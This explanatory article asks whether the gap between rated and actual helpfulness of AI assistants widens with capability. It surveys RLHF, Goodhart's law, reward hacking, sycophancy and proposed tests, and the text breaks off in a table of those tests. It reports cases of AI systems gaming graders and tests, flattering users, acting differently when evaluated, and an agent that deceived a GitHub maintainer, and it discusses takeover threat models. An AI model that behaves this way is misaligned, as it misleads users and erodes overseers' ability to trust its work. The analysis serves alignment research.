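# Does the gap between rated and actual helpfulness grow or shrink as AI models become more capable?

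## What rated and actual helpfulness are, and how the gap between them is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn much of their behaviour from ratings. People, or programs that stand in for them, score a model's answers, and training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer's rated helpfulness is its score. Its actual helpfulness is how well it serves what the person wanted, judged with full information and enough time. The two usually go together, which is why the method works, but they can differ. For example, a reader may give a high rating to a confident but mistaken explanation of a tax rule, and discover the mistake a year later or never.

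Researchers disagree about whether the gap between rated and actual helpfulness grows or shrinks as models become more capable. Some expect it to grow because a stronger model finds more of the rater errors that earn it higher ratings (the exploitation prediction). Under the intent-inference prediction, the gap shrinks because a stronger model is better at inferring what raters meant and then does it. Choosing between these predictions requires some care about who does the rating and what the numbers measure.

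### How a model learns from ratings

A language model is first trained to predict text, so it may continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with a question about Germany. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF, the classic method for turning such a model into an assistant, into three steps. Developers teach the model to answer questions, fit a second model to human preferences, and then train the first model to score well on the second.

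InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022, set the pattern. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how about 40 contractors, the labellers, wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. The labellers then looked at between four and nine outputs for the same prompt and ranked them. From rankings on some 33,000 prompts the researchers fitted a reward model, a network that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number *r*. The fitting makes score differences match the labellers' choices:

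$$P(\text{labeller prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher should thus win about 73% of comparisons.

In the last step the model under training, which researchers call the policy, answers fresh prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards the high scorers. No person needs to read these answers. The algorithm maximises

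$$\text{average } r(x,y) \; - \; \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. Ouyang and colleagues included this penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after quality has stopped. Researchers also use the distance as a gauge of optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training has pushed the policy to raise its rating.

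A "rater" may now be a paid annotator, a user, a reward model, an AI judge or a test suite. Much of the reinforcement learning in 2026 uses a program as the rater, which checks mathematical answers against a key or runs code against tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on a weighted mix of signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

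### Where error enters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three standards for judging an answer. R\* is what people truly want from it, R-human is what a rater with limited time approves, and R-train is the cheaper score that training uses in place of the rater's judgment. R-human is a stand-in for R\*, and R-train is a stand-in for R-human that has the same faults.

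What labellers approve can differ from what users want. The labeller is usually a different person from the user, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only reads a prompt may mistake what its writer meant. Labellers also miss errors and disagree with one another. Those who supplied the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 73% of the time, and a separate group did so 77% of the time. Some of that disagreement is taste rather than error, but training does not distinguish between the two.

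A reward model's score can also differ from the labellers' approval it is meant to predict. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of unfamiliar labellers 70% of the time. That is about as well as one labeller predicts another, so using a reward model in place of a labeller adds little error on ordinary answers. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where a high score is weak evidence of quality.

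Automated checks remove the need for a human to judge each answer, but they introduce errors of their own. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found four sources of error: the answer key, the step that extracts an answer from the model's text, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model alter the checker. In HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, 11% of the problems have wrong reference solutions. Rule-based mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers (in one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct), while test suites and AI judges err more often by accepting wrong ones. Errors matter most for training when they are systematic, meaning tied to some feature of the answer such as its format or opening words, because the model can learn to produce that feature. Random errors give the model no such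 feature to learn and mainly slow training down.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The released model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the primary signal that had held flattery in check. Users' immediate approval of an answer was a poor guide to whether it helped them, even though they were rating answers to their own requests and didn't have to guess what someone else wanted.

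### The gap, and the approval of wrong answers

The rated-actual gap is average rated helpfulness minus average actual helpfulness, with both on the same scale. A positive gap means that ratings overstate the help. (Wang and colleagues subtract the other way round, so overrating comes out negative.)

The simplest case has answers that are either right or wrong and raters who either approve or reject. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that raters approve, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they approve. This last figure, the false positive rate, is the approval of wrong answers. The average rating is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and subtracting *p* gives

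$$\text{gap} = (1-p)f - p(1-a)$$

In words: the wrong answers that got through, minus the right answers that raters turned away. Two invented models show how this behaves.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
| Right answers that raters approve | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 40% | 70% |
| Average rating | 70% | 92.5% |
| Gap | 10 points | 2.5 points |
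| Wrong answers among those approved | 23% | 8% |

Out of 100 answers from model A, raters approve 70 (54 right and 16 wrong), but 60 are actually right, so the gap is 10 points. Out of 100 from model B, they approve 92.5 (85.5 right and 7 wrong), and 90 are actually right, so the gap is 2.5 points. The gap is three quarters smaller for model B, but raters approve 70% of its wrong answers, compared with 40% of model A's.

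Both the gap and the approval rate for wrong answers should be reported, because either alone can mislead. The gap alone suggests that ratings have become more trustworthy, which is fair for a user who acts on every approved answer, since 8% of those answers are wrong, down from 23%. But B's small gap depends on B seldom being wrong. If B were given harder work, on which it was right only 60% of the time, and the approval rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, its rating would be 85% and its gap 25 points, far worse than A's. The gap can also be zero when raters are often wrong, if they reject as many right answers as they accept wrong ones. The approval rate for wrong answers, reported alone, makes B's ratings look less trustworthy than they are, since its 70% applies to only ten answers in a hundred.

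Another reason concerns training. A's raters are 50 percentage points more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one, while B's raters are 25 points more likely. Gupta and Joshi show that when raters' errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the learning signal is proportional to this difference. B's raters therefore give half as strong a signal towards right answers.

Something like the step from A to B occurs in real data. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge the solutions without an answer key. When the answers came from stronger models, the judges accepted slightly more of the right answers and rejected far fewer of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report a similar drop for one AI judge, from 68% of wrong answers rejected to 17%. Zhou and colleagues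 found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and the rejection of wrong answers. This makes it less likely that the drop occurs only because strong models fail mainly on hard problems, where anyone would struggle to spot a mistake. The judges were all AI models, however, and people may behave differently. When comparing two models, Wen and colleagues control for difficulty by computing the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong.

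### Four things "more capable" can mean

Researchers vary different things when they compare a weaker model with a stronger one, and the gap may change differently depending on what they vary.

Some studies compare pretrained models of different sizes. A larger model trained on more text knows more, which raises actual helpfulness, but it also writes more plausible wrong answers, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Larger policies can also gain reward while drifting less from their starting point, and Lambert lists this among the remedies for over-optimisation. But size alone does not make a model helpful. The InstructGPT labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with feedback training to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without it.

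Other studies hold the model fixed and apply more reinforcement learning. This is where a widening gap usually appears. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps rising while quality on other measures peaks and then falls. But whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on what the rater can see. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, from ICLR Blogposts, reran one experiment with a newer model and the full texts supplied, and found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

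A third kind of comparison keeps the network the same and adds search at run time. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes many answers and a rater picks the highest scorer. If model A shows users only the answers its rater approved, actual helpfulness rises from 60% to 77%. Rated helpfulness is now 100%, because the same rater has already approved every answer shown, so the gap widens from 10 points to 23 even though users get better answers. Search can also partly substitute for model size. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the performance difference between a 9-billion and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model shrank by 76%. Longer reasoning before a single answer also adds effort at run time, but this arithmetic does not apply to it because the rater does not select the answer.

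Finally, users compare a later release with an earlier one, but many things change at once between releases. OpenAI describes updates to GPT-4o that each merged many separately tested adjustments, and it added checks for flattery to its release process after the April 2025 episode. If a later release flatters less, the cause may be that the model is more capable or that the developer fixed a known problem. Later releases can also flatter more, as the withdrawn update did.

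### How to estimate actual helpfulness

Nobody observes actual helpfulness directly, so every estimate of it comes from another rater with more time, more information or less exposure to the policy.

The easiest way to measure actual helpfulness is to check responses against an answer key. However, keys contain mistakes and omissions. One research team checked answers that a key had marked wrong and found that 16.4% were right. The larger limitation is that many tasks, such as writing a speech or a letter of condolence, have no key. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57% of what customers asked of the early InstructGPT models, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%.

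Experts without a time limit can judge such things, and they also supply some of the answer keys. For QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, three to five readers with no time limit determine each correct answer. Experts are too expensive to use on a large scale. An argument that misleads a hurried rater may also mislead an expert, which would make the measured gap too small. That bias could well grow as models become more capable, making growth in the gap harder to detect.

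For code, researchers can run tests that the model never saw. Expanding HumanEval to 80 times as many tests lowered measured success by as much as 19% to 29%, so the original tests had passed many faulty programs. However, extended tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report that on another programming set, the original tests accepted 15% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those accepted programs were wrong.

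Later outcomes come closest to what people mean by help. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 participants a shopping task with a stated requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants questioned a chatbot about products whose features they could not see, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement only after giving their rating. The researchers scored true utility as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. They compared two chatbots, one trained on feedback given right after the conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome.

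Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. True utility was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second, and the rates of regret were 64% and 23%. If the ratings are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, as Liang and colleagues do in their simulations, the first chatbot has a gap of 0.53 and the second a gap just below zero. Equating a top rating with a utility of 1 is a convention, and a different one would change both gaps. The difference between them would remain, because almost all of it comes from utility. The experimenters knew what counted as success because they had assigned the requirement. Outcomes in ordinary life are harder to measure because they arrive late and depend on luck and on what else the person does.

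### Why automated graders are an imperfect stand-in for people

Much of the evidence on the gap comes from automated graders, because human judgement is slow and expensive. Wen and colleagues give two reasons why a policy exploits these graders more easily than it misleads people. The automated reward is often simple, and the policy receives it directly during training, whereas a trick that misleads people has to work on raters who were not part of the training. Gupta and Joshi describe AI judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon, and a policy trained against a weak judge until 94% of its outputs read "Thought Process:". A person would reject these responses at a glance, which also limits the harm.

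A gap that appears under an automated grader therefore shows that the policy learned to exploit that grader's errors, and it may overstate the gap that would appear with human raters. The result is more likely to apply to human raters when they share the grader's weakness. For example, a reward model trained on human choices can learn to favor a confident tone, and answers that exploit this may also get higher ratings from the people who made those choices. Test suites don't score tone, so a small gap on coding tasks is weak evidence that the gap is small for medical or financial advice.

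The published error rates of automated graders also do not transfer directly to training. Gupta and Joshi point out that researchers measured almost all of them on fixed sets of outputs, whereas a policy's outputs keep changing during training. They suspect that these measurements understate how often a policy produces wrong answers that its grader accepts, though nobody has yet measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

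## Why theory gives opposite predictions about stronger models

The exploitation prediction starts from systematic rater errors, such as giving higher scores for a confident tone. Training reinforces answers that benefit from these errors along with good answers, even if the model doesn't know the errors exist. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selecting high-scoring answers can be enough to make a rare error common. A stronger model can write a wider range of answers, including persuasive wrong ones that a weaker model could not, while its raters may be no better than before. More of its rating gain would then come from rater errors, which would widen the gap between rated and actual helpfulness.

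Only the claim about stronger models concerns capability. The other claims would be just as true of a weak model with enough training, and most of the mathematics behind the exploitation prediction deals only with optimisation pressure.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and keeps every option whose proxy value exceeds some threshold. With AI assistants, the proxy is the rating and the goal is actual helpfulness.

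In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. An option with a very high proxy value is probably good, but noise has probably raised its score too, so its true value is likely to be lower than the proxy suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. It is the mildest of the four because harder selection still brings improvement, though less than the proxy indicates, and anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can correct for it.

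Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches options unlike those on which anyone checked the proxy. The proxy may have been a simplification that worked only in the range where it was checked, or the underlying relationship may change outside that range, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model will keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality that they measured under heavy optimisation to extremal Goodhart.

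Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and so breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique raises their marks but adds little to their knowledge. Likewise, well-researched answers tend to contain citations, but a model can learn to add citations without doing any research.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure to pursue its own goals. The standard example, possibly apocryphal, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. A language model would do this by actively manipulating the rater. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do that, and warned that the trends they measured might no longer hold once models could.

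Regressional Goodhart can occur with any model, as long as someone selects among its answers. Extremal and causal Goodhart can also occur with a weak model if training pushes it far enough. Adversarial Goodhart is the form most closely tied to capability, because a model needs some understanding of a rater to manipulate them. It is also the form with the least mathematical theory.

### What the formal results assume

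*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that leaves out some of what people care about. One example is a recommendation system with four valuable attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement most easily, so they tell the system to maximise those two.

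Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when every attribute is at 5. But the proxy is then 10 and can still go higher. It peaks at about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at 0. Utility is then also about 14.1, which is less than at the start.

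Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. In the example, the damage is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Their main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall very far and gains in one attribute cannot indefinitely make up for losses in another. In those cases, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level.

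The theorem requires that attributes compete for a common resource, that the proxy never changes, and that the agent optimises it completely. In the same model, people can gain if they revise the proxy over time. The model barely accounts for capability, because it treats the agent as a black box that always reaches the optimum. A more capable agent might get there sooner, but it would have no way to infer what the designers left out, whereas the intent-inference prediction assumes that a stronger AI model will do this.

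The size of rater errors matters, not just what raters overlook. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as actual value plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. They prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can score arbitrarily high while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful. For example, if one answer in a thousand carries an error worth 1,000 points, the average score rises by one point although the other 999 answers are unchanged. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, described earlier, does not prevent this because the policy has barely drifted.

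If the errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to quality, actual value keeps rising as developers relax the penalty, provided that there is no ceiling on how good an answer can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a different argument to show that the outcome depends on the tail of the errors. Normally distributed errors cause only a weak Goodhart effect. Errors with a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal can cause a strong one, in which a higher rating goes with lower actual value among the top-rated options.

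Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which kind of error they make. The scores looked roughly normally distributed when a chat model wrote the answers. They also searched for text that would earn extreme scores. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, and the chat model would almost never have produced the text that earned it. This is decent evidence against the catastrophic case for reward models like those two, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

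Light tails are not enough for safety, because errors may depend on an answer's quality. Suppose raters judge excellent and terrible answers perfectly but make large errors about ordinary ones, equally in both directions. The highest ratings will then go to ordinary answers that raters happened to overrate. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under heavy optimisation even though reward models appear light-tailed.

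A third result concerns a particular systematic error, raters' fondness for answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective. With π₀ as the starting model, and *r* and β again as the score and the price of drifting, that policy gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x* the probability

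$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a weight that grows with its score. Agreement with a user's false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. Under light optimisation, this reduces to having a higher average score.

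In an invented example, a model endorses users' mistakes in 20% of its answers, and training gives those answers an average weight of 1.5, against 1 for corrections. Training raises the share to 27%. For a model that knows its subject better and endorses mistakes only 1% of the time, the share rises only to 1.5%. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears when the starting model is confident in what it knows, whatever the user thinks. This is one of the few results in the formal literature that favour a stronger model, but the advantage has limits. If heavier optimisation raised the weight of answers that endorse mistakes to 99 times that of corrections, the second model would endorse mistakes half the time.

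Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score answers higher for agreeing with the user. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt. Agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the best-scoring of many answers made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. Optimisation can therefore push answers towards or away from the truth, and on most of these prompts it pushed them towards it. Shapira and colleagues attribute the bias towards agreement to the people who compare the answers. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks from users are a riskier training signal than the judgments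 of separate labellers.

All three of these results hold the policy's abilities fixed and vary the pressure on it, or assume that optimisation simply succeeds. That is a serious gap in the case for exploitation, because a stronger model differs in what it knows and can do as well as in how far training has pushed it. (Simulations by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt do vary the agent's ability, and in some settings they found abrupt shifts in behaviour.)

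Wang and colleagues have an explanation for why more capable models would do more reward hacking, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A rater compresses many features of an answer, such as its truth, tone and safety, into one score. Different answers then receive the same score, so a valid proof may rate no higher than a fabricated one. Optimisation pushes the policy into these blind spots, and when developers retrain raters and policy together, the two often settle on shared blind spots. Wang and colleagues expect exploitation to escalate as models become more capable, from padding and flattery to invented reasoning, then to manipulating the judge, and finally to tampering with the tests.

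This hypothesis is unproven, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* qualifies it. Compression alone does not make hacking inevitable, because a single number can rank answers correctly for a particular task. Even when a good answer and a bad one get the same score, training should favour the bad one only if it is easier to produce. Wang and colleagues assume that it is, arguing that high scores in the blind spots take less computation. That may be true for a model that struggles with the task, but it is less obvious for one that can do the task easily.

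### Who expects exploitation

Ajeya Cotra set out the argument at length in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), which describes a hypothetical company that trains one powerful model on a wide range of difficult tasks with human feedback. Raters will sometimes prefer a misleading answer to an honest one, so the misleading answer will earn more reward. A model that can reason well enough about its own situation can predict when this will happen. Cotra concludes that building very powerful AI this way would, by default, probably lead to AI takeover.

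Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, holds a similar view of the danger. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. As Field (2026) summarizes his argument in *'Sock puppets'*, training gives models an incentive to score well rather than to help, and they are learning to game the grading as they grow more complex. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that, during a safety evaluation, posted malicious code on GitHub and created a fake user to persuade a maintainer that the code was acceptable. The agent showed the skill at misleading people that the exploitation prediction requires, but it misled a bystander who was blocking its task, so the case provides little evidence about ratings. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano made a more relevant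 point in another of the lectures, that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

### The case for intent inference

One argument that the gap will shrink is that many rating errors are random, because labellers get tired, misread a line or click the wrong button. Such errors cancel out over many ratings, so fitting a reward model to tens of thousands of comparisons removes much of their effect. Suppose rater errors have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.20 is random and 0.05 systematic. Averaging ten independent ratings of each answer cuts the random part to 0.02. A model that learns from the overall pattern of ratings may therefore judge answers more accurately than any one labeller.

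A model also doesn't have to learn what people want from ratings alone. Training on a large part of the internet exposes it to millions of requests, complaints, apologies and reviews, so it can learn a lot about what people mean before anyone rates its answers. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that human values cannot be very complicated, since almost everyone in a society understands them, and that models will learn these values early in training, before the models become dangerous. In *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge adds that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so a model's grasp of values should extend to new situations at least as well as its skills do. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022)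 that checking work is generally easier than producing it, so people, with help from AI, may be able to judge the work of models more capable than they are.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret RLHF in a way that fits this picture. They start from the same equation as Shapira and colleagues, which has the form of Bayesian inference: a prior belief is multiplied by the weight of new evidence to give an updated belief. The starting model is the prior and the score is the evidence. On this reading, training adjusts a model of human writing to reflect what raters liked, rather than building a score-maximiser from nothing. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal policy would produce only the single highest-scoring text.

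On the Bayesian reading, a more capable pretrained model is a better prior. Suppose that the starting model is 20 times as likely to give a sound answer as a flattering one, and that the flattering answer scores one point higher. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7, so the sound answer remains nearly three times as likely. With β at 0.25, the multiplier is about 55, and the flattering answer becomes nearly three times as likely as the sound one. How well a good prior protects against a bad rating therefore depends on the optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues found nearly the same gap for policies of two sizes. They suggest that a larger policy may simply be a more accurate model of human demonstrations and may not optimise any harder.

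Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, though, and acknowledge that it is only a proxy that policies can exploit. Bayesian updating on misleading evidence leads to misleading conclusions, and giving the evidence more weight makes those conclusions more confident. The penalty may also have little effect in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at the same distance from the starting model. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance but did not measurably improve true quality.

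The last part of the case concerns whether solving a task earns more reward than cheating on it. Suppose that hard-coding the outputs passes a coding task's tests half the time. If a model can solve the task properly in only 30% of attempts, hard-coding earns more reward, so training will push the model toward it. If the model can solve the task in 95% of attempts, solving it earns more. Rising skill therefore removes the advantage of cheating on a fixed set of tasks. But developers move stronger models on to harder problems, where the honest success rate may again be 30%, and a stronger model may also be able to make its shortcut work every time. The outcome depends on whether skill at the task grows faster than skill at the shortcut on the tasks that developers actually use.

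### Predicting raters is different from serving them

The skill that lets a model infer what raters meant also lets it predict where they will go wrong. If raters reliably overlook a certain kind of mistake, a model with this skill will predict that they will overlook it. Averaging over more ratings makes the problem worse, because it removes random rating errors and makes the systematic ones easier to detect.

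Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu gave this problem its best-known form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, which its owners watch through a camera. The owners train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where they are sure of the answer. This training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the AI itself has worked out about the vault, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person looking at the camera image would say. Both give the same answers whenever the image is accurate. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, but the human simulator says it is safe.

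The owners' data do not favour the direct translator over the human simulator. If the owners were fooled in even a few training cases, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes as well as their correct answers. Greater capability does not settle which one training produces, because it improves both the AI's understanding of the vault, which a direct translator would pass on, and its understanding of the owners, which a human simulator would use. Belrose, Pope and Millidge could answer that pretraining may already incline a model towards plain reporting. In the terms of Korbak and colleagues, that is a claim about the prior. Even if it is true, a strong enough reward for simulating the owners could override that inclination.

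A test of whether a model knows what its user wants therefore cannot decide between the two predictions, because under both a strong model would know. They differ on whether it acts on that knowledge when a rater would score something else higher. Some models do take a shortcut and then admit, when asked, that nobody wanted it. Some direct evidence suggests that models understand the rater before they exploit it. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only in models large enough to show, when probed, a measurable understanding of how the evaluator worked. Safety behaviour could partly prevent that understanding from leading to hacking.

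### Which variance grows faster

A single formula can express both predictions. Let the quality of a model's answers vary, and let the rater's error vary independently of quality, both following normal distributions. If someone then picks or reinforces answers for their high ratings, the expected share of the rated gain that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(rater error)}}$$

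Gao and colleagues derive this as their model of regressional Goodhart. Selecting the highest-rated answers increases both quality and rating error, each in proportion to how much it varies. An error that raises every rating by the same amount has no variance, so it doesn't affect which answers are selected.

Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and rater error has a variance of 0.25. Then 80% of any rated gain is real. Now take a stronger model whose answers vary more in quality, with a variance of 4. If it also has many more ways to impress raters without helping, and the error variance rises to 4, the real share falls to 50%. If the error variance rises only to 0.5, the real share rises to 89%. The table also shows what happens to an answer rated two standard deviations above the model's average.

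| | Weaker model | Stronger model, large errors | Stronger model, small errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of quality | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Variance of rater error | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Real share of a rated gain | 80% | 50% | 89% |
| Rated gain | 2.24 | 5.66 | 4.24 |
| Actual gain | 1.79 | 2.83 | 3.77 |
| Gap | 0.45 | 2.83 | 0.47 |

On these numbers, the dispute is over which variance grows faster as models improve. Someone who expects exploitation thinks stronger models will differ most in how convincing they can be, while someone who expects intent inference thinks they will differ most in how much they can help. The actual gain is larger for both stronger models than for the weaker one. Even in the favourable case, the gap in points grows slightly, from 0.45 to 0.47, but a larger share of the gain is real. For the gap to shrink, the error variance would have to stay below about 0.47. Two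 researchers could therefore agree on all the data and still disagree about whether ratings had become more trustworthy, if one looked at the share of the gain that is real and the other at the gap in points.

The formula covers only what selection adds to a model's average answer. A very reliable model's answers are all about equally good, so selecting among them can add little quality. Most of any further gain in rating would then be error, even though the model was helpful to begin with. The formula also implies that actual quality always rises with the rating, though more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, and they conclude that either the errors violate the formula's assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law is involved. Systematic errors are the most likely to violate those assumptions, because a model can learn during training to produce whatever triggers such an error,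 which increases the error variance.

Developers can also reduce rater error without changing the model, for instance by giving reviewers more time or adding hidden tests. Christiano seems to expect this to work for a while. According to Patel's (2026) summary of his views in *Paul Christiano*, fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. On that view, the gap could shrink with each release for some time, then widen once models improve faster than anyone can improve the graders.

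## Which observations separate the two predictions

An observation helps to choose between the exploitation and intent-inference predictions only if it is much more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the observation's probability if the exploitation prediction is right by its probability if the intent-inference prediction is right. An observation is discriminating if this ratio is much greater or much less than 1. Multiplying the prior odds in favor of the exploitation prediction by the ratio gives the updated odds.

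Suppose researchers plan to compare raters' approval of wrong answers from a weaker and a stronger model. They think a rise of at least ten points is 60% likely if the exploitation prediction is right and 15% likely if the intent-inference prediction is right. If they find such a rise, the ratio of the two probabilities is 4, and someone who started at even odds should give the exploitation prediction 80%. If they don't find it, the ratio is 40% divided by 85%, or 0.47, and the same person should drop to 32%. A rise in average ratings might be 95% likely under one prediction and 90% likely under the other. That ratio is 1.06, which moves even odds only to 51%.

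Both sides need to state how probable they think each result is before anyone sees it, because either prediction can easily be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards. Likelihood ratios from independent tests multiply, so two results that each favor the same prediction by 4 to 1 would turn even odds into 16 to 1. Two tests of the same model on similar coding tasks are not independent, so their ratios can't be multiplied this way.

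### Observations that fit both predictions

Average ratings should rise under both predictions, since a model can earn higher ratings by helping more or by exploiting more rater errors.

If the gap shrinks only because accuracy rises, as it does for model B in the earlier two-model example, the change is just as uninformative, because it doesn't show what the stronger model does when it fails.

A single incident shows that something can happen, but not how often, or whether a weaker model would have done the same. More elaborate exploits don't separate the two predictions either, because a stronger model does most things more elaborately, including honest work. If one model redefines "equal" so that every comparison comes out true in one task out of a thousand, and another deletes a failing test equally often, their scores are equally misleading, although the first exploit is cleverer. Reports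 of bad behaviour also grow with use, even if the model doesn't change. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly, a service will have 100 bad conversations in a million and 1,000 in ten million.

Even a fall in detected cheating can fit both predictions. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. High scores on honesty tests can also fit both predictions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model pursuing high scores will behave honestly whenever it believes the grader rewards honesty.

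### Seven tests

The comparisons below should have likelihood ratios further from 1, provided that researchers deal with the confounder in the last column.

| Test | What stays the same | If exploitation is right | If intent inference is right | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval of wrong answers | Raters, time limits and questions | Training on ratings raises approval more for stronger policies | Training on ratings raises it less for stronger policies | Stronger models make subtler mistakes even if they exploit nothing |
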